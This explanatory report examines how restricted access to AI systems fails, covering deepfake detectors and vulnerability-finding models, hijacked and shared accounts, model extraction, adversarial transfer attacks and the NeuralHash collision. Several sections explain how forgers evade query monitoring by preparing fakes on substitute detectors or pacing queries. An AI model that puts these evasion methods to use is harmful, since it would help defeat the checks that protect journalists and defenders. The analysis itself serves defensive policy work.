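# How restricted access to AI systems fails: copied software, hijacked accounts and the limits of query monitoring

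## Restricted access to AI systems and how it fails

A restricted access regime allows only approved users to use an AI system, under set conditions. The provider, meaning whoever controls the system, checks the people and organisations that apply, and those that pass are called vetted users. Researchers proposed such regimes early on for tools that detect faked video, and in 2026 AI companies set them up for models that find and exploit software flaws. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described the general idea as controlled, arm's-length interaction with an AI system instead of open release. These regimes leak in a fairly small number of ways, and the kind of leak largely determines whether the provider can detect it and whether anything can be done afterwards.

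### Why a provider would restrict a system

A detector is a model that judges whether an item is of a certain kind, such as a fake image, malware or spam. Journalists and fact-checkers want detectors for deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that someone has fabricated or altered with AI. But a forger with access to the detector can use a simple script to submit a fake, change it slightly each time the detector flags it, and resubmit it until a version passes. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) write in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that a forger beats a 99.9 percent accurate detector after testing an average of 1,000 variations of the same fake. If each variation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, the expected number of tries is 1/0.001, or 1,000. Independence is a crude assumption because near-identical fakes tend to get near-identical verdicts, which raises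 the number, while a forger who uses each verdict to guide the next change would need fewer tries.

The dilemma in their title is that wider access to a detector makes it easier to defeat. Withholding the detector from everyone is a poor answer, because people checking a suspicious video before an election would have weaker tools or none. This is why there is interest in giving access to some users and refusing others.

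Models that find software vulnerabilities raise a different worry. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers never intended, and an exploit is a working method for using the flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had discovered serious vulnerabilities by the thousand, and none of the major operating systems or web browsers was free of them. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Defenders can use the same search to repair flaws that attackers can use to exploit them. Anthropic therefore gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than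 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

The restriction gives developers time to fix flaws before similar capabilities spread, which Anthropic expected to happen before long. The repair work is large. In a later update, Anthropic estimated that the model had found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects.

The line between restricted and public models has also moved quickly, and a restricted model is often a more permissive version of one that anybody can buy. Less than three months after the first announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards against hacking. It kept Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI has a similar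 split. In an internal test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, its restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent and the general model it is built on completed 1.5 percent, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

A leak does different harm in the two examples. Once forgers have queried a detector enough to know what passes, its verdicts are less useful to every honest user. An intruder who uses a vulnerability-finding model leaves the model as useful as before, but one good answer may be enough to harm whoever runs the flawed software.

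### Copies and accounts

A provider can give users access to an AI system in two ways. It can hand the system over, either as a program to install or as weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Or it can keep the system on its own servers and let users send requests through a web page or an API, which is an interface for programs. Each request then carries a credential, which proves to the server that the request comes from an approved user. Credentials include passwords, API keys (strings of characters that programs attach to their requests) and session tokens, which the server issues after sign-in so that users don't have to sign in again at every click.

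In *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (2021), an essay that followed a workshop with roughly 50 organisations, Jonathan Stray, Aviv Ovadya, Claire Leibowicz and Sam Gregory warned that a detector may reach malicious actors even when only trusted organisations receive it: "Software can be copied, and accounts can be hacked." Their comparison of access levels shows that copying is the greater danger. An attacker who obtains a downloadable detector can take it apart and test fakes against it without limit. If the attacker instead gets into an approved user's account on a secured server, they may produce a suspicious volume or pattern of queries, and the operator can then suspend the account.

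Software copying means obtaining a detector, program or set of weights that runs outside the provider's control. A person running a copy sends the provider no queries, so the provider has no log to read and no account to close. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that anyone who shares a trained model with outside parties cannot know whether those parties have been compromised. The provider's remaining option is to make the copy less useful. A detector's maker can do this by training a new detector with different blind spots. The maker of a vulnerability-finding model can do less, because a newer model makes the old one less useful only by helping defenders repair flaws sooner.

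When users reach a model through accounts, the provider can monitor their queries and revoke their access. Query monitoring means examining the number, timing and content of requests for signs of misuse. Revocation means disabling the account or credential, and it can cut off honest users as well as thieves. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access in June 2026 when a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos, while some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the preview. If ENISA had held the weights on its own machines, Anthropic could not have cut off its access and could only have asked for the weights back.

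Revoking a user's access stops further requests but leaves the user with the answers they already have. Monitoring depends on records of requests, and some customers have contracts under which the provider keeps none. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives this lack of records as a reason for limiting access to the company's more permissive models. It adds that OpenAI may have less information about the user and their purpose when requests arrive through another company's platform. Anthropic requires data retention in its own programme for security professionals but exempts some organisations.

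Monitoring also flags innocent users. A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of innocent accounts or periods that it flags. At a rate of 1 percent a week, a provider with 10,000 honest accounts would have to investigate about 100 of them every week. A security tester doing permitted work can look much like an attacker. How much statistical tests on queries can reduce false alarms depends heavily on what ordinary users do.

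### Four ways an account fails

The wrong person can end up using an approved account in at least four ways, and hacking is only one of them. A measure that prevents one may do nothing to prevent another.

Account hijacking is the unauthorized use of an approved user's credentials, and it does not require a password. In August 2026 Anthropic began locking users out of ordinary Claude accounts after infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and browser data, had taken their login sessions. Zorz (2026) explained in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that two-factor sign-in did not help because it protects only the moment of signing in. After that, the browser holds a cookie showing that the user is already signed in, and a thief with a copy of the cookie can use the account too. Anthropic cancelled the sessions by signing out everyone affected,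 and advised them to remove the malware first.

Defences against credential theft make a stolen credential expire soon or work only from certain places. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted security professionals models with fewer safeguards, requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 its lowest tier no longer accepts API keys. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI checks that API requests come from a network address on an approved list. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations. Replacing the key weekly would have stopped them sooner, unless they could steal the new key too.

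When a vetted user willingly shares an account with a colleague, client or friend, stronger sign-in does little, because the owner will complete it for the other person and will not report the sharing. That leaves rules about who counts as a user, with a penalty for breaking them. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users in an organisation at its middle tier and 25 at the highest, and an individual's approval covers only that individual. An organisation using the API that exceeds its limit loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. However, the limit applies to seats, so two people taking turns in one seat do not change the count.

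Some account sharing is commercial. A relay service resells access by forwarding customers' requests through accounts it controls, so the provider sees the account but not the person making the request. Closing one account does little to stop a reseller with many, so it is more useful to target the service itself. OpenAI forbids members of its cyber programme to resell access or pass outsiders' requests through it. Anthropic's rule is more detailed because security firms legitimately work for clients. With separate approval, a firm's staff may use the model on a client's behalf, but the client receives only finished work and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.

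A fraudulent account is one opened under a false identity or for a false purpose. No credentials are stolen, so resetting passwords is pointless and there is no victim to notice odd activity. The mistake was admitting the applicant, and the remedy is better vetting. Anthropic asks individual applicants for government photo identification and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for a business registration number. A firm that tests clients' defences by attacking them with permission must also provide evidence that outsiders can check, such as recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. But impostors apply through the routes where providers make allowances. SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because these were common routes for fraudulent accounts, and security researchers are among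 the people the cyber programmes exist to admit. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Account theft and the resale of access can overlap. InternetUA's *Anthropic почала примусово виходити з акаунтів користувачів Claude* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks found criminals trading stolen Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini accounts, some of which feed relay services that undercut the official price. Providers can also find it hard to tell which failure has occurred. Сизов's *Хакери крадуть токени Claude у передплатників* (2026) describes a British AI consultant whose measured usage rose from 45 to 55 percent of his allowance while he had nothing running. Anthropic concluded that an outside service had probably been handling other people's requests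 through his account, but could not establish whether someone had stolen his session or the account had been connected to the service deliberately. These two possibilities would call for quite different treatment of the customer. Anthropic suspended the account, cancelled its sessions and refunded part of the subscription.

### Turning an account into a copy

Someone with an account can also copy a model without breaking into the provider's servers. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) defines model extraction as building a working substitute for a model from its answers to queries, whether the result is an approximation or, in some attacks, the model's exact parameters. For language models, the usual method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is legitimate if the provider permits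 it, but is otherwise a form of extraction. Extraction is attractive because a leading model is "expensive to train and cheap to query", according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), whose examples include a campaign run through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Extraction, in which someone trains a substitute model on a system's answers, shares features with both copied software and hijacked accounts. Every query passes through the provider's servers, so monitoring may catch extraction while it is under way, whereas it cannot catch the use of a stolen file. Once the extractor has the answers, the provider cannot recover them by revoking access, and the substitute can run wherever its owner likes. The substitute will usually be worse than the original, by an amount that depends on how many answers the extractor collected and how well chosen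 the queries were. Among the misuse cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, the only one involving its Fable or Mythos-class models was a case of illicit distillation, but those cases include only activity that Anthropic caught.

### Questions to ask of a failure

Failures of restricted access differ in what was restricted (a file, a permissive version of a model, or only its answers), how it got out, and who noticed (the provider, the account's owner or a stranger). They also differ in what monitoring could have detected, whether or not anyone was checking, and in what the provider could still revoke by the time someone noticed.

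Leibowicz and colleagues describe a hypothetical case. A military intelligence official has keyloggers, programs that record typing, planted on several reporters' laptops. One captures a *New York Times* reporter's password for a deepfake detector that Google runs on its own servers. The official uses the password to check whether the detector will catch her next disinformation campaign. Google notices a spike in traffic, emails the reporter and locks the account.

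The software never left Google's servers, but the official used the reporter's stolen password to get the detector's verdicts, which were supposed to be restricted. Google noticed the unusual number of queries. If the official had kept to the reporter's usual pace, counting queries would not have exposed the misuse. Google could still revoke the password, but the official had already read the verdicts she wanted, and the keylogger is still on the laptop, where it can record the reporter's next password.

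## Deepfake detectors reserved for vetted users

The stolen newspaper password comes from a set of scenarios that Leibowicz and colleagues wrote to work out how widely developers should share a deepfake detector. Wider access makes a detector easier to defeat, which they call the detection dilemma. In 2021, technology companies built most detectors, but many of the people who needed them were reporters, fact-checkers and human rights investigators outside those companies.

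The paper is based on a consultation with ten people and contains no experiment of its own. Three participants worked in research and development at global media organisations, three came from large technology companies, two were machine learning researchers, and two were specialists in human rights and misinformation. They met for three one-hour workshops and then had three weeks to comment on the ideas. The paper is therefore good evidence of what informed people were worried about, but weak evidence of how often forgers attack detectors or steal access to them.

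Leibowicz and colleagues concluded that there was no "best" approach and recommended a middle course, which they called "goldilocks exposure". Sharing a detector too widely helps forgers learn to beat it, while sharing it too little means that fewer researchers work on detection and most defenders miss the latest advances. They proposed tiers of access, in which a few trusted organisations would hold the strongest detectors and civil society hubs would get weaker versions through a monitored service with a cap on queries. The hubs would vet the users in their own networks and could lose access if they vetted carelessly. An item that could do serious harm would move up to a stronger detector.

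A forger can learn a detector's verdict without having an account, which is one reason to ration the strongest detectors. If a platform labels or removes a fake immediately, the forger learns that it was detected. A delayed response is harder to interpret, and a platform-wide statistic reveals nothing about any single item. A newspaper also discloses a verdict when it debunks a video. The more publicly people use the detector, the more verdicts forgers can learn, even if accounts are restricted.

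Researchers also disagree about whether secrecy is worth pursuing. Carlini and Farid rejected obscurity as a defence in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), arguing that a defence is interesting only if it survives an adversary who knows it is there. Leibowicz and colleagues object that this ignores the history of fraud prevention, which often depends on keeping methods obscure for a while. Measurements from 2026 give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps.

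### Six levels of access

Stray and colleagues listed six levels of access to a detector, from handing over everything to letting only the developers use it. The table adds what the provider can see and undo at each level.

| Level of access | What an intruder gains | Can the provider see the use? | Can the provider revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source code, training data and working program | The detector's method and its likely blind spots, plus unlimited testing | No | No |
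| 2. Program that runs on the user's computer | Unlimited testing, and a program to take apart | No, unless the program reports back | Not reliably |
| 3. Service open to anyone | Repeated testing, up to any limit the provider sets | Yes, though it may not know who the customer is | Yes, but the customer can sign up again |
| 4. Secured service for vetted users | Verdicts under a vetted user's name | Yes, account by account | Yes |
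| 5. Detection on demand, through an analyst | A verdict on each item the analyst accepts | Yes, the analyst handles every item | Yes, the analyst can refuse |
| 6. Developers only | Nothing, short of breaking into the developer's systems | Yes, unless someone steals a copy | Yes for staff, no for a stolen copy |

Levels 3 and 4 can run on identical software, but they differ in vetting, which makes it harder for a suspended user to return. A forger blocked by an open service needs only a new email address, while one blocked by a secured service needs another victim or another convincing false identity.

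In detection on demand, a human analyst runs the detector, so the person asking never has access to the software. The analyst also controls how quickly items are checked, so a forger posing as a journalist cannot submit hundreds of variations of one video without someone noticing. The process is slow, and every item takes up an expert's time.

Only full access lets users improve a detector, because they need its code and training data to do so. A newsroom with an account on a secured service gets only verdicts, and if these are unreliable for its language or region, it can do little except report the problem.

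### Testing fakes on a substitute

According to Stray and colleagues, a "suspicious volume or pattern of queries" can expose an intruder in a vetted user's account. Their essay gives no data on ordinary use, and the claim depends on how forgers work. A forger who uses blind trial and error against a 99.9 percent accurate detector sends it about 1,000 queries. A reporter who checks 20 items a week would take about a year to send that many, so even a simple query count would be enough to flag a forger who sent them all in one afternoon.

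However, a forger can do most of this searching away from the provider's servers. Detectors trained for the same task on similar images tend to rely on similar clues, so an alteration that fools one often fools another, an effect researchers call transfer. A forger can train or download a substitute detector, test fakes against it for as long as they like, and submit only the finished fake to the real one.

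Carlini and Farid showed in 2020 that an attacker with full access to a deepfake detector can defeat it. Their main target was a leading detector of the time, trained on 720,000 images, half real and half made by an image generator called ProGAN. It could also recognise the output of ten generators it had never seen. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With full access, they reduced the detector's AUC to 0.0005 by making changes to images that were too small to see.

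Carlini and Farid then built an attack on the same detector without using it. They trained a substitute detector with a smaller network and a simpler procedure. The substitute made about three times as many errors as the target and had an AUC of 0.85. They altered fakes until the substitute's AUC fell to 0.003, then gave the same files to the target, whose AUC dropped from 0.96 to 0.22. At that level, a detector usually rates fakes as less suspicious than real photographs. They called this the weakest of their attacks and also the most realistic.

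Their substitute had a helpful similarity to the target, since both were trained on ProGAN images. The detectors and generators of 2020 are also long out of date, but later work has found the same weakness in newer detectors.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) presents 216,000 images altered to fool seven detectors at once. The theory was that an alteration that fools several detectors exploits a weakness that others share. The images worsened the performance of every detector tested outside the original seven, and some also got past commercial services. In one example, the researchers took an AI-generated picture that had affected the stock market in 2023 and added noise computed on an academic detector. A commercial service judged the original to be fake with 70 percent confidence and the altered version to be real with 91 percent confidence.

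RAID is a severe test. The researchers did not compress the images as social networks do, which can weaken the alterations. Their strongest setting also let each colour value shift by about an eighth of its range, which a careful viewer might notice. They warn that a good score on their images does not prove a detector robust, because a forger could still attack it directly.

Reconstruction-based detectors regenerate an image with a diffusion model and check how well the copy matches the original. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found that these detectors were also highly vulnerable, even to alterations prepared on another detector by an attacker who did not know the target's training data or method.

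The most detailed measurements come from Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of preliminary training and five sets of training images. For each detector, they used two attack methods to alter 2,000 fakes to fool it, then tested the altered fakes on all the others. The table gives average success rates, counting only fakes that the target detector had caught before they were altered.

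| What the forger can use | Share of those fakes that passed |
|---|---|
| The target detector itself | More than 99 percent |
| One substitute, averaged over all possible choices | 7 or 20 percent, depending on the attack |
| The best result from many dissimilar substitutes | 64 percent |
| The best result from all 59 other detectors | 96 percent |

The last two figures are upper limits because they count a fake as passing if any of its altered versions passes, and a forger can find out which version works only by querying the real detector. For the 64 percent figure, Mamede and colleagues excluded substitutes that shared the target's network design or had been trained on all of its fake training images. That left 30 or 40 substitutes for each target and, with two attack methods, 60 or 80 versions of each fake.

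These numbers give a rough estimate of how many queries a hijacked account would have to send. A forger who wants one particular fake to pass would need at most 60 to 80 checks to try every version, compared with about 1,000 by blind trial and error, and could stop at the first success. A forger who doesn't mind which fake gets through would need about five checks on average, if one in five passes and the outcomes are independent. Carlini and Farid point out that if a detector catches 90 percent of fakes, someone who needs only a plausible profile photo can simply upload different ones and expect one to pass after about ten attempts.

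The claim about suspicious queries therefore holds for a forger who repeatedly queries the detector to find a fake that passes, but is much weaker for one who has already prepared the fake elsewhere. Eighty near-identical versions of one picture would look strange coming from a reporter, but the provider would have to compare the content of the uploads to notice, because 80 checks spread over a month may not stand out. Five checks of unrelated pictures could be an ordinary morning's work. A stricter statistical test would catch more intruders but also raise more false alarms, and no test of queries can catch a forger who prepares a fake on a substitute detector and publishes it without querying the real one.

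Keeping a detector secret still helps. In these tests, a forger with a copy of the detector succeeded almost every time, while one with a single arbitrarily chosen substitute failed at least four times in five. Much of that protection disappears once the forger can see the detector's verdicts and choose among prepared versions of a fake. Keeping the verdicts from leaking is therefore more valuable than hiding the detector's design.

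Most detectors start from a network already trained for another purpose, and many of those networks are public. When the substitute and the target shared the same preliminary training, the attack success rate was 9 percentage points higher with one method and 21 points higher with the other. Building a restricted detector on a well-known public model therefore probably makes a forger's work easier, even if nobody steals a password.

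Mamede and colleagues tested research detectors without special defences and trained each configuration only once. Many of the detectors were mediocre to begin with, and the average AUC on a broad mix of fakes was 0.75. A well-defended commercial detector might resist better, although Eddoubi and colleagues' tests of commercial services give little reason to count on it.

### Who is left with the weaker tools

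Restricting a detector harms the people it excludes. When Stray and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, most detectors were private tools that large companies used on their own platforms, open-source research software, or commercial products that almost anyone could buy. Journalists, courts and civil society groups could not get the private tools, and the open-source and commercial ones were easier for forgers to study. Marginalised groups were worst placed, as they often had neither forensic training nor contacts who did.

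Vetting can widen the gap, because providers can more easily approve applicants they already know or whom a known organisation vouches for. Leibowicz and colleagues warned that restrictions might ease the dilemma in wealthy countries but leave poorer ones with little access, unless someone paid for local vetting organisations and forensic services. They also acknowledged the counterargument that unequal access to working detectors may be better than equal access to detectors that forgers have made useless.

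The tools available to people without special access vary in quality. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues tested six free ones in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (2026). Three were AI classifiers, which return a verdict and a confidence score. The other three were forensic platforms, which display traces such as compression differences for a person to interpret.

The best classifier, FaceOnLive, got 79 percent of 150 images right, and the other two got 68 and 66 percent. An experienced investigator who could only zoom in on the images got 94 percent. The classifiers rarely labeled a real image fake, but they detected only 48 to 70 percent of the fakes. All three missed all ten fakes made with HeyGen, a commercial tool for generating avatars. The forensic platforms, tested on a separate set of 100 images, instead led investigators to mistake real images for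 fakes. Investigators using one of them, InVID & WeVerify, accepted only 38 percent of the real images as real.

The results show what the tools miss when nobody has altered the fakes to evade detection. The numbers are small, though, and the human score comes from one professional, whose skill most newsrooms could not match. Rettinger and colleagues did not test any restricted detectors, so their figures cannot show how much better the vetted users' tools are. In a later conference version, they recommend the public tools for early sorting but not as standalone evidence, and advise investigators to escalate cases where the person and the tool disagree.

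Paying for a detector does not reliably solve the problem. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a small benchmark that compared paid services, general-purpose AI models and free detectors on the same images, found that no type was best overall. Commercial tools also differ in which files they accept. One of those tested on political deepfakes in *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) accepted only three image formats, which is inconvenient for anyone checking files sent by a source.

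WITNESS, an organisation that supports people who use video to document human rights abuses, uses the term "detection equity gap" for the difference between what detectors can do technically and how useful they are where people most need them. Part of this gap would remain even if every provider dropped its restrictions. In *TRIED* (2026), WITNESS staff members anlen and Wojciak attribute much of the gap to training data that lacks local languages, accents and public figures. Detectors also struggle with files that messaging apps have compressed repeatedly. Opening up a detector that was not trained on a particular language gives speakers of that language a poor tool, but it also lets somebody retrain it. *TRIED* cites a benchmark in which open-source detectors improved considerably when trained further on deepfakes that had circulated in the real world.

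WITNESS's own response is escalation, the fifth level in the table. Its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force connects fact-checkers, journalists and civil society groups with specialists in synthetic audio, images and video. The specialists analyse a suspicious item and return their findings, so a small newsroom can benefit from strong tools and from the specialists' expertise in reading the results. That expertise may help more than the tools, since fact-checkers often told WITNESS that they had trouble interpreting a bare confidence score.

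How well the detectors work depends heavily on the recording. A clip that supposedly featured Russia's president had one speaker and no background noise, so the analysts could trust their results more. Loud music interfered with the analysis of a recording attributed to the president of Georgia. The detectors failed on a suspected radio conversation from Sudan's civil war because radio audio differed too much from their training data. A video said to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too poor in quality for the tools to be effective, and some specialists in the network decline such cases.

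Some requests concern real recordings that somebody has dismissed as fake. A candidate for vice president of Ghana, for example, called a video of his own speech a deepfake. The analysts concluded that the video was authentic but struggled to give evidence for this, because it is harder to show that a recording has not been manipulated than to point to a manipulation.

Escalation answers the equity objection in a limited number of important cases. It gives the person asking no direct access to the detector, and it can reach countries where no provider has vetted anyone. But it cannot serve every local reporter with a doubtful clip, and it may be too slow for fast-moving falsehoods. Carlini and Farid put the half-life of a tweet at minutes and argued that most of the contest online is over within hours. Published findings from escalated cases can also help forgers, although forgers would learn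 far less from a few considered reports than from an account that gives them instant results.

### Rules that open detectors to everyone

While researchers were debating how tightly to restrict detectors, the *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) required some companies to offer them to the public. It applied to makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors. Each had to provide a free detection tool for images, video and audio. The tool had to accept uploaded files and links, and programs had to be able to query it through an API. The penalty was $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation.

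The required tool is much narrower than the detectors Leibowicz and colleagues discussed. It has to determine only whether the provider's own system made or altered an item. The Act makes this easier by requiring providers to put a hidden disclosure in what their systems generate. The disclosure must name the provider and the system and, where technically feasible, be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The tool can look for that disclosure instead of judging whether a face looks synthetic. If it finds nothing, the item may still be a fake from another company's system.

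The Act allowed a provider to place "reasonable limitations on access" to its detection tool if it could point to a real threat to the security or integrity of its generative system. This condition covers threats to the generator and does not mention the detection tool. If someone was using the tool to practise removing the hidden disclosure, a provider that wanted to cap queries would have to argue that the disclosure was part of the generator's integrity. The clause justifies limits in response to a specific attack better than it justifies a permanent list of vetted users.

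The privacy rules limit monitoring even more. A provider could not collect or retain personal information from the tool's users, apart from contact details that people volunteered with feedback. It also could not keep submitted files longer than it needed to comply with the section. Under the California definition that the Act adopts, personal information can include account names and network addresses, which a provider would use to notice one person submitting the same picture 80 times. The rules have a good purpose, since a journalist may not want an AI company to know what she is checking, but they rule out most of the monitoring that a secured service depends on.

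The Act's requirements have changed repeatedly. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms and camera makers that begin in later years. On 30 September 2026, about eight weeks after the Act began to apply, California enacted another bill, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of a European working group, who described Europe's marking and detection rules as aligned with California's.

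SB 1000 widened the law and rewrote the detection duty. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) says the law now covers anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, however few people use it. An analysis of an earlier version, written for the California State Assembly, notes that the bill renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", which better describes what it does. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explained that the version pending in August would also have let providers rely on a third party's tool. The access and privacy clauses described above are the 2024 wording, which applied during those first eight weeks.

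Google had begun to open its own checker to the public before the law took effect. Its SynthID system puts an invisible watermark in content from Google's AI models. In May 2025 the company announced SynthID Detector, a website that checks for the watermark, and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. This arrangement was close to the secured service in the table. In November 2025 Google let members of the public upload an image to its Gemini app and ask whether the image carried the watermark, and it added video the next month.

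Making a watermark checker public carries some of the same risk as making a deepfake detector public, because a forger can edit a picture until the checker no longer finds the mark. But the forger gains less from this, since anyone who wants an unmarked fake can use a generator that adds no watermark. Leibowicz and colleagues similarly argued that marking content at its source would catch people who rely on consumer apps, such as a school bully or a small-time propagandist, but would not stop a state intelligence service.

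## Detection software copied from users' machines

Some detectors have to run on the user's own device, perhaps because it may be offline or because the provider has promised not to look at the user's files. These detectors are at the second of the six levels of access, where the provider gives users a working program but keeps the source code and training data.

Anyone who controls the device can find the model's files, work out its structure and calculate how each small change to an input would change the result. They can also run the program on one input after another until one gets past the detector. Neither activity appears in the provider's logs. Several defences make a program harder to analyse, but very few stop someone who has a copy from running it.

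### Apple's NeuralHash

In early August 2021, Apple announced a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud, its online storage service. The system relied on NeuralHash, a model that calculates a perceptual hash. A hash is a short string of bits calculated from a file. Changing one pixel of a picture completely changes its cryptographic hash, so a cryptographic hash matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash is supposed to stay the same, or nearly the same, when somebody resizes or compresses a picture, and to differ between pictures that look different.

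*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation. A neural network with 1.8 million parameters reduces the picture to a list of 128 numbers, z, which marks a point in 128-dimensional space. Ninety-six fixed planes divide that space. For each plane, the program records a 1 if the point lies on one side and a 0 if it lies on the other. It does this by multiplying z by a fixed matrix B and keeping only the signs of the 96 results. Pictures whose points fall in the same region get the same 96-bit hash.

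Apple had promised a system that, according to OSnews, would find known abuse images without Apple learning anything about pictures that did not match. A server can calculate a photo's hash only if it can read the photo, so Apple planned for the phone to calculate the hash and compare it with an encrypted list of hashes supplied by child protection organisations. Apple would be able to decrypt and review the matching photos only after an account had passed a set number of matches.

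Apple put NeuralHash on its customers' devices without vetting anyone, so it was not a restricted access regime in the usual sense, but Apple had published neither the model nor the list. Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) noted that the model was already in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's operating system. On 17 or 18 August (reports differ), a GitHub user called Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction of the model, with instructions for extracting the files from a current Apple device. Hours later somebody announced a collision, two different pictures with the same hash, according to press reports collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021).

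Apple replied that the published version was not final. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against*, it also said that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022. The extraction was at most one cause, because critics had objected at least as strongly to the threat to privacy and to the chance that governments would add political material to the list.

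Struppek and colleagues showed how useful a copy of the model is to an attacker. They took the network and the matrix from a Mac and rebuilt the model on their own machines. To check it, they ran 100,000 pictures through their version and another extracted copy, and the outputs differed in only one of 9.6 million bits.

The researchers then tried to forge matches. The real list was secret, so they made a stand-in from 20,580 photos of dogs and tried to alter 10,000 other pictures so that each had the same hash as one of the dog photos. This worked for about 90 percent of the pictures, usually with changes that were hard to notice. A forger who could do the same with hashes from the real list could send harmless-looking pictures to an innocent person and get that person's account flagged, or could overwhelm the human reviewers with false matches.

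Evading a match was even easier. Struppek and colleagues changed the hash of every picture they tried, using alterations too small to see. They counted a single changed bit as a success, which is a weak test if the system also accepts near matches. But they still succeeded every time when they required at least half the bits to change, with only a slight loss of visual quality.

Some ordinary edits, made without any access to the model, also changed about a third of the hash's bits on average, so part of NeuralHash's weakness did not depend on the leak. With the copy, an evader can confirm that an edit has changed the hash before uploading anything.

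Commentators disagreed about how much the collision mattered. Schneier on Security called the system a bad idea from the start and faulted Apple for considering the cryptography but not how adversaries would treat the system as a whole. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argued that the collision was unsurprising and barely changed the situation. That seems right about false matches, which would have had to pass the match threshold, the second check and a human reviewer before doing any harm. But those safeguards do not help when the phone fails to match a picture that it should.

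### Antivirus engines in criminal hands

Antivirus vendors have had this problem for much longer. An antivirus engine detects malware, and vendors sell it to the public because it has to run on the machines it protects. A malware writer can buy a copy and test a new file against it. Testing against every major product takes more work, and some criminals made a business of doing it for others. Police call these businesses counter antivirus services.

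Scan4You opened in 2009 and became one of the largest of these services. Trend Micro, an antivirus vendor that helped investigate it, reports in *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* that it checked files against more than 35 antivirus engines. A single scan cost 15 cents, and $30 a month bought 100,000 scans. The operators ran the engines on many virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server). They had to update each product regularly and stop it from reporting suspicious files to its maker. Trend Micro estimated the service's revenue at only about $15,000 a month in 2013, although it was used in some very large crimes.

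One Scan4You customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from American shops, costing one retailer roughly $292 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*. Another customer developed Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers, and used Scan4You's API to build the scanning into its toolkit. Police arrested Ruslans Bondars, one of the service's operators, at the same time as a second man, Jurijs Martisevs. A federal jury in Virginia convicted Bondars in May 2018. The judge later sentenced him to 14 years and found a loss of $20.5 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*.

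Malware writers could have got much the same technical service from VirusTotal, a legitimate site where security staff check files they find on their networks. It runs each uploaded file through many engines and returns their verdicts, but it also shares the files with security companies. A malware writer who uploaded 50 successive drafts would give those companies 50 samples, including the finished version before anyone had used it. This sharing deters most malware writers, so VirusTotal does not need to limit queries or vet its users to keep them away. Scan4You promised its customers that it would not share their files.

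A public deepfake checker could copy this arrangement only at a price, because its honest users include journalists with unpublished material.

Scan4You's checks of web addresses did leave a trace with the security vendor Trend Micro. The service added these checks to its file scans in April 2012 so that criminals could see whether security products were already blocking their sites. Trend Micro keeps its ratings of web addresses on its own servers, so every check reached those servers. That summer, its researchers were following a group that spread malware through hacked advertising systems. They noticed that queries about the group's newest web pages came from a few network addresses in Latvia minutes before the attacks began. The same machines also regularly looked up a dummy address that Scan4You used to test whether its scripts still worked.

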